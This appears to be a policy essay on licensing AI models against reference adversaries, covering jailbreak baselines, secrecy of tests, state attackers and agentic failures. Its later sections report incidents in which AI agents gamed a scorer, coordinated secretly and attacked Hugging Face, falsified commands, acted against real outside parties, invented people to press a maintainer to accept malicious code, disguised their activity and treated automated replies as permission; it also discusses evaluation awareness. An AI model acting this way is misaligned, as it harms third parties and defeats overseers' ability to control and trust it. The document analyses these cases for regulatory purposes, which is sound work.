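An attacker with a fixed budget becomes more capable every time somebody releases a better AI model. AISI's automated technique for generating jailbreaks already does work that used to take experts many hours. By December, real attackers could therefore be much stronger than the one described in a specification written in January.

The simplest reply is to let the attacker use any model or tool on public sale on the day of the test. His budget and hours then stay the same while his tools improve, and nobody has to rewrite the rule. The regulator would still need to review the other figures regularly and retest systems already in use, because those systems would have passed against older tools.

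Regulators also need a second baseline for deciding what counts as harmful help, and it should probably not move in the same way as the first. OpenAI's version 2 thresholds compare a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether an attacker could cause the harm without general-purpose AI. The Frontier Model Forum's new draft scale for rating jailbreaks instead compares a jailbroken model with whatever else an attacker could use at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three. The capability gain score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new rates low however easy it is to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

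A moving comparison is sensible for the Forum's purpose of deciding which jailbreak to repair first. In a licence rule, it could weaken every developer's safeguards in turn. If one company released a capable model with poor protection, a jailbreak of any similar model would offer attackers nothing new, and that model's developer could argue that its safeguards no longer mattered. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn about companies that measure their risk against competitors'.

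In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve a badly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. He thinks a developer who uses all the available protections can make a closed model very secure, but not perfectly secure. An attacker who can choose among models behaves like the one who chose between targets A and B, so testing against a reference adversary protects the public only if the regulator requires it for every model with the same dangerous abilities. For open-weight models, the access row would have to include the weights, and few dangerous models could pass with present methods.

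### How much to publish

If a regulator announces that safeguards must withstand 480 hours of work, a determined group may plan for 1,000. The NRC keeps secret the number of attackers that reactors must be able to defend against for this reason. Meta withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance openness with security. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House does not plan to publish its evaluation framework, although it asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

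Secrecy protects a chatbot less than it protects a reactor, because anyone with an account can attack a chatbot and see what happens, while a terrorist cannot rehearse against a plant's guards. Knowing the regulator's figure of 480 hours adds little to what an attacker can find out this way. Secrecy is more useful for the test questions, the working jailbreaks and the steps of a weapons project. A regulator could withhold these and still publish the seven attributes and the pass mark.

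Semafor makes the case for openness by noting that drugs and cars are not approved through secret tests. It also suggests that the government may have little worth hiding yet because the science is so immature. If so, publishing the tests would do almost no harm and would let outsiders improve them. Because of secrecy at the NRC, outsiders still cannot settle whether the agency assumes too few attackers.

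### Attackers backed by states

No company can be expected to keep out RAND's level 5 attackers forever, so a standard that required this would stop all development. But a standard that ignored states would leave out some of the most capable users of a stolen model.

The NRC made plant owners responsible for attackers up to a defined level of capability and the government responsible for those above it. The same division could work for AI if part of the government actually took responsibility for the more capable attackers. *After Mythos*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the National Security Agency help developers detect threats to their systems on a voluntary basis. That would be a start, but it is a much weaker commitment than the air force's responsibility for a hijacked airliner. RAND has since studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear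 one, as models for AI, and warns that overly strict requirements could hold back small firms and innovation.

The division also works less well for theft than for sabotage. If attackers overwhelm a plant's guards, the containment building may still hold, and troops can retake the site. Once a foreign agency has copied a model's weights, it can remove the safeguards, and neither the company nor the government can get the copy back. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies, though he offers no direct evidence. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models.

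A regulator could set the misuse adversary when the public first gets access to a model, and the theft adversary before training begins, when there is no model to steal yet. This would put the theft test earlier than most licensing proposals do. If a planned model would be dangerous in the hands of a level 5 attacker and the company can resist only level 3, the regulator would have to decide whether the government can provide the missing protection or the company should delay training.

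## What changes when the AI system itself pursues a goal?

The attackers so far have been people who misused or stole the AI model. A model that works for hours or days with little supervision may also defeat safeguards when nobody has asked it to. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe cyber harm.

An AI agent that cannot finish its task one way may try another, and the obstacle it tries to get around may be a safeguard. Replacing a worn bearing in a reactor pump does not lead the pump to find another way to fail. A licensing body could analyse the agent's behaviour as a malfunction, treat the model like an untrustworthy employee, or create a separate category for it. The choice affects what evidence an applicant has to supply.

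### The incidents of July 2026

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and datasets.

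OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records on its premises for six days, and they reported what they found in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents soon worked out the flags by another route, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to read their records and reject flags obtained that way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not turned on such a check, so the agents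 could have got full marks with the flags they already had.

METR studied the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping other agents (an agent could have several motives). An AI model sorted the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. They also found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

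Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its security tests. An outside company's test environment had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The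 maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to CyberScoop, a private testing company reported unsanctioned actions on the internet at about the same time.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, again without the filters. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

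### The case for treating it as a malfunction

A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming the models have their own aims. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior", which suggests the folk-tale genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. The testers asked for a flag, and the agents tried to get it by whatever route remained.

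The test conditions also made the behaviour more likely. Misconfigured instructions led some of AISI's agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. OpenAI points out that AISI did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board. Anthropic's three breaches may have a simpler explanation, since a model told to attack a simulated network could attack a real one by mistake if somebody had connected the two.

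If these are malfunctions, engineers can find the cause, fix it and test again. OpenAI reports some success with this approach. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed within its limits for longer. It also found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in ordinary use. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with new monitoring, it caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and judged all those it missed to be of low severity.

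But forgetfulness cannot explain why an agent writes down a rule and then breaks it. Impossible tasks cannot explain all of AISI's cases either, because some agents went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI later rewrote the instructions for the Astra simulation to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

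The agents also responded to the safeguards they met. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A failure rate measured before the developer adds a safeguard may not hold afterwards, because an agent, like a human attacker, may adapt to the safeguard.

Even if the behaviour is an artefact of testing, it can harm real companies and people, such as Hugging Face and the maintainer. Developers and testers routinely run models with fewer restrictions than customers get, so a licensing body would have to include these conditions in its hazard analysis.

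### The case for treating it as an insider

A dishonest employee has legitimate access to a nuclear plant, knows its routines and can wait for a quiet night. Reactor regulators already include such a person in the design-basis threat. An AI agent with permission to change a company's software is in a similar position, and an analyst could likewise ask what it can reach, what damage it could do and who would notice.

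American nuclear plants vet employees with background checks, a psychological assessment and drug tests before giving them unescorted access. Supervisors and colleagues must then watch for worrying changes in behaviour and report them. Some of these measures would work well on an AI model, but others would hardly work.

| Protection | Human insider | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | References and records from a life the employer did not arrange | Mostly tests that the developer or an evaluator arranged |
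| Repeated trials | Rarely possible | Thousands of runs of the same situation |
| Evidence of intent | Conversation and behaviour | Written reasoning as well, if it is accurate |
| Deterrence | Loss of a job, prison | Uncertain |
| Colleagues | Different people, who may object | Often copies of the same model |

The agents' written reasoning greatly helped METR's investigators follow the attack. This was partly because the agents made little effort to disguise it, apparently assuming that the scorer would not look at it. But about 7% of the records contained commands that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Even small experiments are a concern, just as a plant's security chief would worry about an employee who had only tested a way to replace the camera footage.

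Deterrence through penalties is doubtful because some agents accepted certain failure at their own task to help other copies. They ran experiments that could end their own session or ruin their chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results.

The greatest difference from a human insider is that an AI system's colleagues may be copies of it. Suppose that one plant employee in 1,000 would agree to sabotage, and that a sensitive job requires two people. If their willingness is independent, both would agree in one pair in a million. Two copies of a model with the same instructions and messages may nearly always make the same choice, so the chance that both agree could stay close to one in 1,000. At OpenAI, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious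 and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Objections from copies can therefore sometimes work, but they did not stop the attack.

### The case for a third category

Strategic failure, in which a system defeats its safeguards in pursuit of a goal, can occur even when people gave the system that goal. In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the agents were trying to pass a test set by people, and AISI concludes that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". A regulator can therefore use the category without deciding whether a model has desires or ambitions.

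Strategic failure is easier to test for than ambition. Suppose a hospital's server starts refusing its AI agent's deletions until a backup is complete. If the agent's earlier deletions came from a misread log, the refusals should end the problem. If the agent responds by editing the log or looking for another account with permission to delete, the barrier has redirected the failure rather than stopped it. Testers could put such obstacles in front of an agent and count how often it stops, asks for help or works around them.

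A separate category for goal-directed AI also captures features that the categories for random failures and attackers would miss. The model can select the conditions in which a safeguard fails, which a worn bearing cannot do. Its tendencies come from a training process that the developer controls, unlike those of a saboteur. The next retraining may change every copy, so vetting a model once, as an employer might vet a recruit, would not be enough.

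The malfunction view could still prove to be the better one. According to The Decoder, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to establish whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably address the root causes. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. If OpenAI traced the behaviour to a few badly designed tasks, and removing them stopped it even in unfamiliar situations, ordinary fault-finding would have worked. If the behaviour returned in new forms whenever a task became hard enough, the case for a separate category would be much stronger.

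### What does ten runs in 122 mean?

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. These figures apply to that challenge, with internet access on, filters off and that mix of models, so they don't estimate the chance that a model will attack somebody during ordinary use.

The mix has a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, so the runs divide as follows:

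| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The overall 8% therefore describes none of the models well. With twice as many runs of Mythos 5, it would probably have been higher.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A later run could therefore go wrong because an earlier one had. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3–23%. The equivalent number of independent runs could be lower than 30, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

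Repeated runs of one model all use the same weights. They can still be a fair sample of what that model does in one situation, just as repeated tosses can show that a coin is biased. But 43 runs of Mythos 5 on nearly the same challenge provide little evidence of how it would behave on another task.

The Hugging Face figures are almost impossible to treat as a rate, because the agents messaged each other and shared weights. Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents took part, or 58%, and the same calculation would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 56–61%. But participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's server. A licensing body should probably count this as one event with 700 participants.

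An invented example shows how sharing changes the risk. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a company. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

There is a 70% chance that at least one agent gets in, whether or not the agents can communicate. If they cannot, 1.2 of them get in on average. If the first to succeed tells the others, all 1,200 can get in.

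The Astra results are similarly uncertain. If AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit both percentages, Astra completed the attack in 14 runs and Sol in three. The intervals would be about 18–43% and 2–17%, so Astra would probably be more likely than Sol to complete the attack in this test, though the size of the difference would be unclear. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI also first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the figure may apply mainly to agents that are already stuck.

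OpenAI, however, found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Socket, a company that sells software security, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings. Both those findings and OpenAI's result could be right. Astra could behave better than Sol on ordinary work and worse when a safeguard blocks its only remaining route to a goal. An average over ordinary coding tasks would hide that difference, because most of them give a model no reason to attack anyone.

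### When the model can recognise a test

Unlike a pump, some AI models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This ability is known as evaluation awareness. AISI calls it the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its own alignment tests.

Suppose a model completes 10,000 test sessions without a serious failure. If the sessions are independent and resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At 100,000 sessions a day, that would be at most about 30 failures a day on average.

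Now suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 sessions show what it does when it takes the situation to be real, so the upper limit rises to about three in 1,000, or 300 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the clean record sets no limit on failures in use, and adding another million recognisable tests would not change that.

The developer would also have trouble measuring the 90%. It can count the sessions in which the model writes that it may be in a test, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and behave no differently. Comparing the model's behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same test would be more informative, though even the realistic version might contain a clue that the testers missed.

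Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that mistakes a real website for part of a game may attack it because it expects no consequences. AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on how far the agent in its July incident believed it was in a fictional scenario. A regulator should therefore not assume that harmful behaviour is always more common in real use than in tests.

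Some researchers go further. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence that a model is hiding its misbehaviour. Whether it is depends on how often each kind of model passes. Suppose that reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model hides misbehaviour. A model of that kind always passes, and an honest one passes 90% of the time because it occasionally makes mistakes. After a pass, the probability that the model is hiding something is

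0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%.

The pass has made the reviewers very slightly more suspicious. If the test were realistic enough that a deceptive model passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower the probability that the model is deceptive to about 2%. A realistic test can therefore reassure the reviewers, but they need some idea of how often a deceptive model would pass it.

Navaie also argues that a numerical target like aviation's one in a billion would not be meaningful for AI alignment, which lacks the necessary base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. He would instead demand stronger evidence where the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

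Tests of ability have this problem to a lesser degree. It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks a dangerous tendency. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Those successes prove that the model can break into that network, whether or not it recognised the test. AISI thinks that the models can probably do more than these results show.

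### Evidence before release may come too late

The July incidents all happened while developers or evaluators were testing models. A licence that governed only public release would not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The incidents support Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model.

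OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. For Astra, OpenAI says it began monitoring each agent's complete record, including its reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company. Its governance framework can also cover internal use when a model might get round oversight.

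These steps amount to an argument that a model is safe enough for the next stage of its development, which is close to what a licensing body would want. But the company still sets the standard and judges its own evidence. Outside checking seems rare in alignment research too. In Navaie's pilot study, none of the ten papers examined cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although with a sample that small, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28%.

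The argument also depends on whether earlier or smaller models are a good guide to the next one. A long record with a similar design is often reasonable evidence about mechanical equipment. But a regulator who had judged Astra by GPT-5.5's clean record in AISI's simulation would have expected almost no supply-chain attacks.
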